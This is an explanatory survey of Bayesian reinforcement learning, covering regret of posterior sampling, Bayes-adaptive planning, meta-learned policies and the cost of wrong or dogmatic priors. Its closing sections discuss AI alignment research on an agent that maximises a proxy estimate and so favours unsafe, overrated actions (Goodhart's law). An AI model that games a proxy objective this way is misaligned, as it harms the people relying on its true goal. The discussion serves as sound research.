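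Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the Bayesian regret of unmodified posterior sampling over K episodes is of the order of √(SAτ³K), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with K. This improves on the 2013 bound by a factor of √S. The new bound allows any correlations between parts of the MDP under the prior, whereas earlier bounds of similar strength required parts of the MDP to be independent. It is also minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth under every prior.

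This is weaker than Bayes-optimality, which means having the lowest regret under the agent's prior. In the example, the totals of 7 and 0.42 both stay constant as K grows, so a bound proportional to √K can't distinguish them. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) separates the early regret from the rest in a bandit with d unknown normal parameters. Posterior sampling incurs a one-off regret from exploration that grows with the width of the prior, followed by regret of order σd√T, where σ is the noise in the rewards. The two machines have no noise, so all their regret is one-off.

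The choice of benchmark can also hide the gap. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies agents that learn a prior from a series of related tasks, and measures their regret against an oracle that knows the true prior. But the oracle uses posterior sampling, so an agent could match it and still fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy. Bayesian regret is also an average over MDPs, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that this average can be low even if the algorithm learns slowly in some of them.

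In one of Strens's experiments, a maze with 264 states, posterior sampling at first collected less reward than a method with a hand-designed exploration rule, but later caught up. In the first 20,000 steps, posterior sampling collected 750 and the other method 1,508. In the eighth block of 20,000 steps, posterior sampling collected 1,864 and the other method 1,856, both close to the estimated optimum. These scores come from a single maze, so they don't measure average return under a correct prior.

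The long-run comparison can even favour posterior sampling. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a Bayes-optimal agent that looks only a bounded distance ahead may never learn to act optimally in the true environment. One example is the reversible case continued for ever, with each reward counting half as much as the one before. At p = 0.3, trying the unknown machine is worth 1.02 and staying with the known one is worth 1.2, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown machine, even in the good world. Posterior sampling eventually finds the better machine, but the Bayes-optimal agent discounts so steeply that the later gains don't make up for the risk of trying it.

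### Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, also sample one MDP at a time, but they use the samples to evaluate plans that respond to what the agent observes. Their algorithm, BAMCP, builds a tree of possible future histories before each real action:

1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior.
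2. Simulate a future in this MDP. At each history in the tree, choose an action by a rule that looks only at the results of earlier simulations that passed through the same history.
3. Add the simulated return to the running average of every history and action along the path.
4. Repeat many times, then take the real action with the highest average.
5. Observe the result, update the posterior and search again.

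The rule in step 2 picks the action with the highest value of

> average return so far + c √(log N / Nₐ),

where N is the number of simulations that have reached this history, Nₐ is the number that then took action a, and c is a constant. The second term makes sure that the search keeps testing actions it has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple default policy plays out the rest.

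In a thousand simulations of the reversible version at p = 0.3, about 300 take place in the good world and 700 in the bad one. All of them start from the same history, so they share one set of averages. After a first pull of the unknown machine, they split by payoff. The simulations that paid 1 are all in the good world, where the search settles on pulling again, and those that paid 0 are all in the bad world, where it settles on switching. As this happens, the average for starting with the unknown machine approaches its true Bayesian value, 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 6.78.

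This works only if the same MDP lasts for the whole simulated future. If the algorithm instead drew a new MDP from the starting posterior at every simulated step, a payoff of 1 in round one would give no information about round two, and the unknown machine would seem to pay 0.3 on average in every round. Trying it once would seem to be worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7, less than the 6 for staying safe, so the agent would never try it. Redrawing at every step amounts to planning in the average MDP, where there is nothing to learn.

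The algorithm could redraw safely if it first updated the posterior on the simulated history, but it would then have to apply Bayes' rule at every step of every simulation. Guez and colleagues prove that holding one draw fixed gives the same distribution of simulated histories without the updates. For example, a slot machine's payout rate might be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Simulations with high rates are more likely to produce a win on the first pull, so they make up a larger share of the simulations that continue after a win. The average rate in that group is 2/3, the same as Bayes' rule gives. The proof requires that the choice of action not depend on which MDP was drawn. Posterior sampling violates this condition because it chooses its actions by solving the drawn MDP.

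BAMCP's estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit, up to a small error set by the depth at which each simulation stops. But there is no useful guarantee for a finite number of simulations, and the search can miss a good policy for a long time if it lies in a part of the tree where most returns are low. Guez and colleagues tested the algorithm on bandits, where Gittins indices, scores that rank the machines, give the Bayes-optimal action. It had trouble only when the choices were nearly tied. In one such case, the unknown machine had an expected payout rate of 0.47 and the known one paid 0.5, but the unknown machine was still the better choice by about 0.004 out of a total of about 10.09.

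On a standard nine-state problem with two loops, BAMCP earned a total reward of 387.6 in 1,000 steps, compared with 377 for posterior sampling and 400 for the optimal policy. Another method merges several sampled models into one optimistic model. It performed worse with more samples because the merged model became too optimistic and the agent explored too much.

### Why exact planning is so expensive

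The number of hyper-states grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps, which makes exact planning very hard in a general MDP. Small bandits are easier because many histories lead to the same belief, so the planner can merge them. With two machines that each pay 0 or 1 at random, ten rounds can produce about a million histories, counting the agent's choices, but only 286 tables of wins and losses. Guez and colleagues found that merging histories improved BAMCP only slightly, because the search already concentrates on a few promising paths.

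Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, propose measuring a problem's difficulty by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather the information that removes all uncertainty. Once nothing is left to learn, the agent faces an ordinary MDP and can stop tracking its belief. In the reversible example, the remaining problem is trivial after one pull of the unknown machine, however many rounds are left. Their exact algorithm based on this idea is still intractable, so they also give a practical approximate algorithm that groups similar beliefs together.

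### Training a policy with memory

Another approach does most of the computation before deployment. For each of many training episodes, the designer draws a new MDP from the prior, runs a policy with memory in that MDP without revealing which one it is, and adjusts the policy to raise its return. This is a form of meta-learning. The policy is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Its weights can stay fixed after training because the policy adapts through its memory.

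Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour. With N sampled MDPs, the training process maximises

> (1/N) Σ U(π, μₙ),

which approaches the Bayesian objective U(π, β) as N grows. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. Among the training episodes that begin with a particular history, the MDPs already occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes, for the same reason as in BAMCP. As there, each MDP has to last for the whole episode, or the network would have nothing to gain from remembering.

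The training objective determines whether an agent learns posterior sampling or Bayes-optimal behavior, and Ortega and colleagues give separate recipes for the two. A network trained to predict the best action in the drawn MDP would learn to give the unknown machine a probability of 0.3 in the first round. An agent that sampled its actions from these predicted probabilities would reproduce posterior sampling with a new draw every round. A network trained to maximize its own return would learn to try the unknown machine in the reversible version and avoid it in the trap version.

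In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with 20-step episodes and known Bayes-optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged to the same behaviour. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into the statistics a Bayesian would track, such as counts of wins and losses, and back again. This is good evidence for small problems. In larger ones, the network may be too small to represent the best policy, or training may stop at a worse one, and there is usually no exact solution to compare it with. Standard training also reproduces the Bayes-optimal agent's indifference to risk and ambiguity. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022)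 had to change the training procedure to produce agents that avoid either.

Ghosh and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that has learned from limited data and must now act in a new situation. They call its problem an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state, and here the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in. Each episode begins with an MDP drawn from the posterior given the training data, and that MDP stays fixed until the episode ends. If the prior is correct, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return in the real test.

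In one of their experiments, an agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained by a standard method repeated the same wrong guess in every round, because during training its first guess had always been right. Posterior sampling with one draw per episode would have the same problem. The Bayes-optimal policy guesses the most probable label first, then the next most probable, and so on. Ghosh and colleagues remark that the usual argument for posterior sampling is weak in such settings, because the agent is judged on a single episode and has no later ones that could benefit from its exploration.

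The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for policies that learn from a fixed dataset and keep adapting after deployment. Such a policy can try an uncertain action and abandon it if the result is poor.

### Approximate posteriors

The results for all three procedures assume samples from the true posterior. Nobody can draw such samples exactly for large models, so a common substitute is an ensemble of a few equally weighted neural networks, trained separately on the same data. Planning then converges to the best policy for the ensemble, which may be a poor one for the posterior.

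Planning with only a few sampled models can lead to mistakes even if each sample is an exact draw from the prior. Suppose an agent replaces the 30% chance of a good machine with four such draws. With probability 0.24, none of the four is good, and the agent never tries the unknown machine in the reversible version. With probability 0.08, at least three are good. The agent then plans as if the chance of a good machine were at least 75%, tries the unknown machine in the trap version and earns 3 on average instead of 6. More simulations or longer training with the same four draws won't correct either mistake, because the error is in the distribution the agent plans for.

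More networks would reduce this kind of error, but they would not make the ensemble a posterior. The networks differ because they start from random weights and sometimes because each is trained on a different sample of the data. Where there are no data, their disagreement depends on network design and training method, and it need not match the probabilities Bayes' rule would give. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, the ensemble will show little uncertainty about it.

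Ensembles can still be useful. Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels from each of four video games. On new levels, the combined policy did better than a standard algorithm in three games and about as well in the fourth. They call their method a crude approximation. It combines memoryless policies, so it could not carry out a strategy like elimination. NEUBAY, the offline algorithm of Ni and colleagues, trains a policy with memory and uses a single network from its ensemble for each simulated future. A policy that maximizes NEUBAY's objective is Bayes-optimal for the ensemble, so its performance in the real environment depends on how closely the ensemble matches the true posterior.

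## How much does a wrong prior cost?

Most agents don't know the true distribution over environments. They may have an estimate from a limited sample, an expert's guess or an ensemble of neural networks. A wrong prior may not reduce the agent's reward at all, or it may eliminate almost all of it. The loss depends on how far the prior is from the truth, whether the error changes the agent's actions, and whether those actions produce evidence against the prior.

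### A bound for the Bayes-optimal policy

Let β be the true distribution and β′ the agent's prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Suppose every return lies between 0 and H. Let π and π′ be the Bayes-optimal policies under β and β′, respectively. The agent follows π′, so compared with π it loses U(π, β) − U(π′, β).

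Consider first what happens to a fixed policy ρ when only the prior changes. Going from β to β′ moves a total probability of ε from some MDPs to others, and this changes the average return by at most H times the probability moved:

> |U(ρ, β) − U(ρ, β′)| ≤ Hε.

The agent's loss is the sum of three differences:

> [U(π, β) − U(π, β′)] + [U(π, β′) − U(π′, β′)] + [U(π′, β′) − U(π′, β)].

The outer two terms are at most Hε each. The middle term is never positive, because π′ is the best policy under β′. The loss is therefore at most 2Hε.

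Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) prove a bound of this form in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*. Their bound is twice as large because they sum the absolute differences between the two priors, which gives twice the total variation distance.

The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two machines for all H rounds, where one machine pays 1 per round and the other pays nothing. The left machine is the good one with probability 70%, but the agent believes the probability is 49%. It therefore chooses the right machine and earns 0.4H less in expectation than it would have with the left, just under the bound of 0.42H.

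The bound is usually much larger than the actual loss. In the trap version of the two-machine example, suppose the agent believes that p = 0.9 when the truth is p = 0.3. It tries the unknown machine and earns 3 on average, when staying safe would have earned 6. The loss is 3, while the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.6 = 12, more than anyone can earn in the game. The bound is this large because it covers the case where one policy is better than another by 10 in one world and worse by 10 in the other, a swing of 20. In this example, staying safe is better by 6 in the bad world and worse by 4 in the good one, a swing of 10, which would lower the bound to 10 × 0.6 = 6. The agent also expects to gain 3 by trying the unknown machine, and subtracting this expected gain from 6 gives the actual loss of 3.

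A wrong prior causes no loss if it doesn't change the policy. For example, an agent that believes p = 0.59 when the truth is 0.3 still correctly stays safe in the trap version. If the belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of the threshold at 0.6, the loss is ten times the distance from the truth to the threshold. The loss doesn't depend on how far the belief is on the wrong side, so believing 0.61 leads to the same loss as believing 0.99.

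Total variation distance also ignores how similar two MDPs are. If one prior puts all its probability on a machine paying 0.700 and another puts all its probability on the machine paying 0.701, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. The bound is then useless, even though using one prior in place of the other would hardly matter.

Rimon and colleagues use their bound to study how many example environments a designer needs to estimate a prior. Their method places a small bell curve around each example and adds the curves up. If the true density is smooth and has d dimensions, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)) with n examples. Halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples in one dimension and about 4,000 times as many in ten. When an agent searches for a goal on a semicircle, a single angle describes each environment, so the prior has only one dimension. A general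 MDP with five states, two actions and two possible costs has 70 dimensions by their count. A designer who knows nothing about the MDP's structure therefore can't expect to estimate the prior accurately.

### Why posterior sampling can be more sensitive

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a corresponding bound for posterior sampling that draws a new model every round. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts H rounds, posterior sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

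> 2H²ε

less than posterior sampling with the correct one. The number of rounds enters squared, whereas it enters only once in the bound for the Bayes-optimal policy.

One factor of H comes from the number of rounds in which the two versions of the agent can act differently. Before any data, their action probabilities differ by at most ε. The gap can grow later, because a surprising observation can turn a small difference between priors into a large difference between posteriors. But such observations are rare, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that the average gap in any round is at most 2ε. Over H rounds, the probability that the two versions ever choose different actions is therefore at most 2Hε. The other factor of H comes from how much they can lose if that happens, which is up to 1 in each of the H rounds.

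A variant of the trap version shows the effect of both factors. Suppose every unknown machine is bad, but the agent gives the good world a probability of 1%. The Bayes-optimal policy for this belief stays safe and loses nothing. Posterior sampling has a 1% chance of springing the trap in each round until it does so. Its average loss is about 0.32 over ten rounds and about 22 over a hundred, roughly 70 times as much.

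A slight change in the prior can also change the Bayes-optimal policy completely, but only near a threshold where the old and new policies are almost equally good under the agent's prior. Posterior sampling doesn't maximise expected return under its own prior, so there is no similar guarantee that a change in its policy will have little effect on that return.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the H² factor is unavoidable in the worst case. With many rounds, many more machines than rounds, and a small enough ε, some pairs of priors give a loss of about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. For algorithms that draw n models before each action, the upper bound is n times as large, so it grows without limit as n does, even though exact Bayes-optimal planning keeps its bound of 2Hε. The bound keeps growing because the proof for n draws does not depend on how good the resulting actions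 are.

The theory covers errors in the prior for each unknown quantity and in how the quantities are related. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent played ten rounds with six machines whose average payoffs were correlated. The performance of a version that learned the average payoffs from earlier episodes but treated the machines as unrelated levelled off well below that of a version that also learned the correlations. When the correlations must be learned, the number of episodes in the guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of machines, compared with the square if they are already known.

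Both bounds are useful only for small errors. The agent cannot lose more than H, so 2Hε becomes uninformative at ε = 1/2. The bound for posterior sampling becomes uninformative at ε = 1/(2H), which is 5% for ten rounds and 0.05% for a thousand. Longer games require a different argument that accounts for what the agent learns.

### One true environment and a grain of truth

Often there is only one environment to deal with and no real process that draws it. Let μ be that environment and let β now stand for the agent's own prior. Regret is never negative, so the Bayesian regret is at least as large as the contribution from μ alone:

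> Σ β(ν) R(π, ν) ≥ β(μ) R(π, μ).

Dividing by β(μ) gives

> R(π, μ) ≤ Bayesian regret / β(μ).

The agent's loss in the true environment is at most its expected loss under its prior, divided by the prior probability it gave that environment. If that probability is zero, as when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment, the bound puts no limit on the loss.

In the reversible version, the agent that gives the good world a 1% chance loses 4 if the world is good and nothing otherwise, so its Bayesian regret is 0.04. Dividing that by 0.01 gives a bound of 4, which equals the agent's loss in the good world because all the regret comes from that world.

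To see how the bound behaves in long games, we need to know how fast Bayesian regret grows. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that posterior sampling with K machines and rewards between 0 and 1 has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(TK) after T rounds, whatever the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy for those T rounds has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so the same limit applies to it. In the true environment, either agent's regret is then at most

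> 14√(TK) / β(μ).

The average loss per round shrinks towards zero for any positive β(μ). This is the usual argument that realizability (a "grain of truth") is enough. If the reversible version lasts at least 149 rounds instead of ten, even the agent with the 1% belief stands to gain enough that it tries the unknown machine at once and corrects its mistake.

The bound is less useful in short games. With two machines, it falls below the trivial loss of 1 per round after 1,568 rounds if β(μ) is one half, but only after 3.9 million if β(μ) is 1%. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that recommends articles to a new visitor. The site may have only a few chances before the visitor leaves, so it helps little if the site would eventually correct a wrong prior.

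In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) find the regret rate for posterior sampling with two machines and two candidate models. Let β(μ) be the prior weight on the true model μ. If no single observation can change the odds between the models too much, regret over T rounds is of the order of √(T/β(μ)) when β(μ) is low and √((1 − β(μ))T) when it is close to 1. Both rates match lower bounds up to constants. A prior weight of 1% on the truth therefore multiplies the worst-case rate by 10, rather than by 100 as in the general bound. In the hard cases, one machine is only slightly better than the other, so evidence for the true model builds up slowly.

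The proof uses the fact that, if the true model generates the data, the average of 1 divided by the truth's posterior probability never changes. If an agent gives the truth a prior probability of 1%, this average stays at 100. In most runs the posterior probability rises towards 1, so in a few unlucky runs it must fall far below 1% to keep the average at 100. Non-Bayesian methods can also be sensitive to a bad starting guess. Liu and Li note that EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm with adjustable starting weights, depends on those weights in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors.

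A grain of truth may not help when mistakes are permanent. In the trap version, suppose the agent believes p = 0.9 and the world is bad. It springs the trap in the first round and loses 0.6 in every round of the game. Its Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so dividing that regret by β(μ) gives no useful guarantee.

### Confident errors

When an agent can correct a false belief, the time this takes depends on how strongly the agent holds it. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) derives a lower bound on this "burn-in" cost for a prior that puts most of its weight on one wrong option and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The bound applies to algorithms that never favour an option over one with a higher posterior probability of being best.

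One example is the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, with eight possible doses and a reward of 1 for each cycle in which the patient's exposure to the drug falls within the target range. If the prior puts 80% on a wrong dose and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, it favors that dose over the correct one by 28 to 1. If a wrong dose succeeds 20 percentage points less often, the expected loss before the algorithm identifies the right dose with 99% confidence is at least 6.02. This equals about 30 cycles at a suboptimal dose, but the treatment in this example has only 12. At 90% confidence, the loss equals about 15 cycles.

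The wrong prior adds only about 10 of the 30 suboptimal cycles. With even prior odds, the same formula still gives about 20 at 99% confidence, because similar doses take that long to tell apart. The number of added cycles rises slowly as the prior becomes more confident in the wrong dose, because each observation multiplies the odds and so shifts their logarithm by a roughly constant amount on average. Increasing the prior weight on the wrong dose from 80% to 99% raises the total from 30 to about 40, and each further factor of ten in the odds adds about 7.

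A milder error can do little harm even in a short treatment. In a simulation of 10,000 patients over 11 cycles, posterior sampling had a regret of 1.66 with a prior from a pharmacological model and 3.07 without that information. When Shufaro and colleagues biased the model's calibration, the regret with the prior rose to 1.83 at worst. Posterior sampling could correct the model's mistakes as results came in, whereas a policy that followed the model's first recommendation throughout had a regret of up to 3.60, more than the 2.97 for standard dosing by body size.

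But an agent must keep exploring to keep learning, and a confident prior can stop it from exploring. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, study an algorithm that plans in the average MDP but gives itself extra reward for actions whose results are uncertain. They construct a problem with two machines in which the prior is wrong and leaves little uncertainty. With high probability, the algorithm then keeps choosing the worse machine, and the number of suboptimal steps grows without limit. The extra reward doesn't help because the algorithm calculates it from the agent's uncertainty, which the false prior has made small. The theorem covers only one scale of that reward, so a larger one might still help. With common weakly informative priors and a suitable scale, the same algorithm has nearly the best possible guarantee.

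Old data can mislead an agent in much the same way. Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, analyse a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with observations from a related problem. The designer states how far each machine's average payoff might have shifted since then. In their simulation, the two best machines paid 0.6 and 0.5 on average, and the allowance for a shift was 0.05. The outcome depended on what the old data showed about the best machine:

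| Best machine's average in the old data | Average plus allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Full guarantee: regret grows logarithmically |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | Regret still grows logarithmically, but with a weaker guarantee |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | No guarantee: regret grows linearly in the simulation |

In the last case, even the most generous reading of the old data put the best machine below the second-best one. With 500 old observations per machine, the algorithm chose the second-best machine in almost every one of 100,000 rounds. Prevost and colleagues note that a fixed amount of old data does no lasting harm because the algorithm eventually returns to its usual rate, but the simulation shows that this can take a long time. The harm was smaller when the old data came from a learning algorithm, which had rarely played the machine that looked bad and so had collected fewer misleading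 observations.

### Beliefs the agent never tests

An agent can hold a false belief forever even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly and gives the truth substantial weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weight on every computable environment. They call priors that cause this "dogmatic".

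Start with any ordinary prior ξ of this kind and any computable policy π, however poor. Now add a hypothetical environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, this environment pays 0 and continues to pay 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to this punishing environment and a small share, in proportion to a number ε, to ξ. (This ε is not the distance between priors.) After rescaling, the weights are

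> 1/(1 + ε) on the punishing environment and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ.

While the agent obeys π, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), since it yields no reward in the punishing environment. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects π to yield more than ε on the same scale.

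If the familiar option is reasonably good, even a moderate weight on the punishment can keep the agent from trying the alternative. Suppose the unknown machine pays 1 in every round, but the agent gives this a probability of 59% and gives the other 41% to a trap that doesn't exist. The agent expects an average of 0.59 per round from the unknown machine and 0.6 from the known one, so it stays with the known machine. It therefore learns nothing about the trap and makes the same choice in every later round, losing 0.4 each time even though it considers the truth more likely than not.

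The agent can't detect a wrong prior from its record of predictions. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the correct value. Its forecasts can be right about everything it observes and wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently. For the same reason, a wrong prior does less harm to a system that only predicts. When Bayesian predictors of this kind forecast a deterministic computable sequence, changing the universal prior adds at most a constant number of errors, because the data arrive whatever the predictor believes. There is no such limit for an agent whose beliefs determine which data it collects.

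In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make the agent expect later punishment if it deviates from a particular policy, and so keep it following that policy even if it gets only one bit in three right. Random guessing would get half right. But if the agent cares only about the next reward, later punishment doesn't affect its choices and it learns to predict well.

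Dogmatic priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that the constructions behind them should count as unnatural, but such priors are hard to rule out on principle. One could require the prior to be simple relative to some reference programming language, but choosing that language raises the same problem. A better prior wouldn't be a complete solution either. *AIXIjs* (2017) restates a theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy learns to act optimally in every computable environment, because at some point the agent expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

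A dogmatic prior can keep an agent on a bad policy only if the agent considers permanent punishment possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* connects the problem to environments from which an agent cannot recover. Leike and Hutter identify ergodic MDPs, in which no mistake is permanent, as an important exception. If the agent considers only such MDPs and becomes ever more far-sighted, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to optimal behaviour.

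Another remedy is to explore more than is optimal under the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration to AIXI, for instance through posterior sampling. In the example with the imaginary trap, posterior sampling would draw the good world with a probability of 59%, and the agent would soon discover the better machine. If the trap were real, the same exploration would trigger it. Leike and Hutter make this objection to algorithms with guaranteed exploration, which may have to take actions even when they assign a high probability to disaster.

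### Cheap and expensive errors

A prior that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow. The bound for a single environment extends to a true distribution over environments. If the true distribution never assigns any set of MDPs more than c times the probability that the agent's prior assigns it, the agent's average regret is at most c times the Bayesian regret under its own prior. For example, if one unknown quantity is normally distributed and the agent's prior has the right mean but twice the right standard deviation, c is 2. If the prior has half the right standard deviation, no finite c works, because the prior assigns far too little probability to extreme values. With d independent quantities, each given twice the right standard deviation, c is 2^d, so the advantage of a wide prior weakens as the number of unknowns grows.

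The regret an agent expects under its own prior also grows slowly as the prior widens. In the bound from *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, the prior's width affects long-run regret at most logarithmically, whereas earlier bounds multiplied long-run regret by the width.

The exact shape of the prior can matter even less. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations in which regret grew at the same rate under normal, t, exponential and beta priors, although heavy-tailed and asymmetric priors made the early results more variable. These simulations compared families of priors, which is a less demanding test than using a prior concentrated on the wrong answer.

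A wider posterior isn't always safer. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Their agents scored higher when the researchers made the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, even in a game designed to test exploration, although they warn that too little uncertainty can be worse than too much because an agent may never try the best action. They trace the higher scores to wrong assumptions, including normal priors on the network's weights. After training in 18 environments, the weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a prior with heavier tails improved the results. When several assumptions are wrong at once, one error can partly make up for another.

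In the table for the two-machine example, a hopeful agent loses reward in the bad world because it tries the unknown machine, and a fearful agent loses reward in the good world because it never does.

| Version | Error | Loss over 10 rounds | Loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Too hopeful | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reversible | Too fearful | 4 | 400 |
| Trap | Too hopeful | 6 | 600 |
| Trap | Too fearful | 4 | 400 |

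Only the hopeful error in the reversible version causes a fixed loss, because the agent discovers its mistake after one round and can then correct it. In the trap version, the hopeful agent discovers its mistake too late to correct it, and the fearful agents never discover theirs in either version.

An agent must be far more pessimistic to wrongly avoid the unknown machine in the reversible version than in the trap version. Over 1,000 rounds of the reversible version, it avoids the machine only if it gives the good world a probability below about 0.15%. In the trap version, it does so at any probability below 60%.

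## Can doubt about the prior be put into a larger prior?

A designer who suspects that a prior is wrong could plan for the worst case. Bayesians reply that this suspicion is just more uncertainty, which an agent handles by assigning probabilities to the possibilities. On this view, the designer should broaden the prior instead of adopting a worst-case rule.

### A prior over priors

Suppose an agent has several candidate priors β₁, β₂ and so on, and gives candidate βₖ the weight wₖ. Their mixture,

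> β̄(μ) = Σ wₖ βₖ(μ),

is itself a probability distribution over MDPs. A policy's average return under β̄ is the weighted average of its returns under the candidates, so planning needs no new rule. Statisticians call this a hierarchical prior.

In the two-machine example, suppose that either 10% or 50% of the unknown machines in the hall are good, and the agent considers both equally likely. For a single game, the chance of a good machine is 30%, and the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain that 30% of the machines are good. The two agents differ once they play again with a new machine from the same hall. If the first machine was good, the probability that 50% of the machines are good rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the new machine has a 43% chance of being good. If the first was bad, that chance falls to 24%. The certain agent stays at 30% either way.

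If the agent hedges between candidates and βₖ is the correct prior, its average regret is at most its Bayesian regret under β̄ divided by wₖ. This follows from the earlier bound for wide priors, because βₖ assigns any set of MDPs at most 1/wₖ times the probability that β̄ assigns it. With ten equally weighted candidates, the average regret is at most ten times the Bayesian regret under β̄.

Savage's axioms support the stronger claim that a rational agent has to treat its doubts this way. Savage derived expected-utility maximisation under a single prior from axioms about preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities. The central axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. *Two out of three ain't bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) explains that this principle also underlies Bayes' rule and gives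 the agent two attractive properties. The agent's choices depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism), and it carries out its earlier plans (dynamic consistency).

The axioms allow only one kind of uncertainty. But the prior they support is correct only in the sense that it accurately represents the agent's beliefs.

### Does another level help?

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs escapes Goodhart's law. A real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so when it maximises expected value under the estimate, it is again maximising a proxy and tends to choose actions that the estimate overrates. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. A distribution over the possible errors in the estimate would also be an estimate, which creates a third level, and so on. The team suspects that the extra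 levels don't help, because the first estimate should already have included everything the agent knew. If another level improves it, the agent made the first estimate poorly.

The regress is less alarming than it sounds because a prior over priors over priors averages out to one distribution over MDPs, and only the quality of that distribution matters. The first attempt is often poor because designers overlook possibilities. In the example of the sometimes faulty gauge, an agent that is sure it works expects a true value of 4 from a score of 8. An agent that allows a one in a thousand chance of the fault expects only 0.08. Adding doubt about whether a working gauge has an error variance of 0.9 or 1.1 would barely change the first agent's answer, from 4 to about 3.9. A further level is useful when it adds a missing possibility, but it isn't guaranteed to add one.

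One of the team's simulations has this kind of gap. The proxy tracks the true value closely for safe actions and hardly at all for unsafe ones. An agent that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones can ignore the unsafe actions' scores. When the agent had only an estimated distribution, Goodhart's law reappeared because of the unsafe actions. The team then considered "soft" optimisers, which deliberately stop short of the highest score, but had not finished testing them.

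### Demski and Armstrong on realizability

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed representing uncertainty about an AI system's goal instead of fixing one objective. Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is partly a response. The debate is about uncertainty over goals, but most of it also applies to uncertainty over environments.

Demski first objects that Bayesian guarantees usually need realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses must be true. An agent is a small part of its world, so it cannot hold an exact model of that world among its hypotheses. If every hypothesis is false, the agent's beliefs may swing indefinitely as conflicting evidence arrives.

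Armstrong replied that, in his approach, the right goal is whatever a specified procedure constructs from human preferences, so a large enough set of hypotheses includes it by definition. The agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem, but it needs preferences that would let it recognise a problem if one came up. Demski still expected a method that doesn't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because people may not have an exact utility function at all. Armstrong's reply is also of limited use for environments, because a designer can't make a model of the weather true by definition in the way they can define the goal.

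Demski would instead require calibration. Suppose options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers those estimates, and might then prefer options estimated at 0.989. It can do this without a hypothesis that explains the error. But it must observe the error often enough to correct it, so calibration offers little protection in extreme cases that the learner has rarely encountered.

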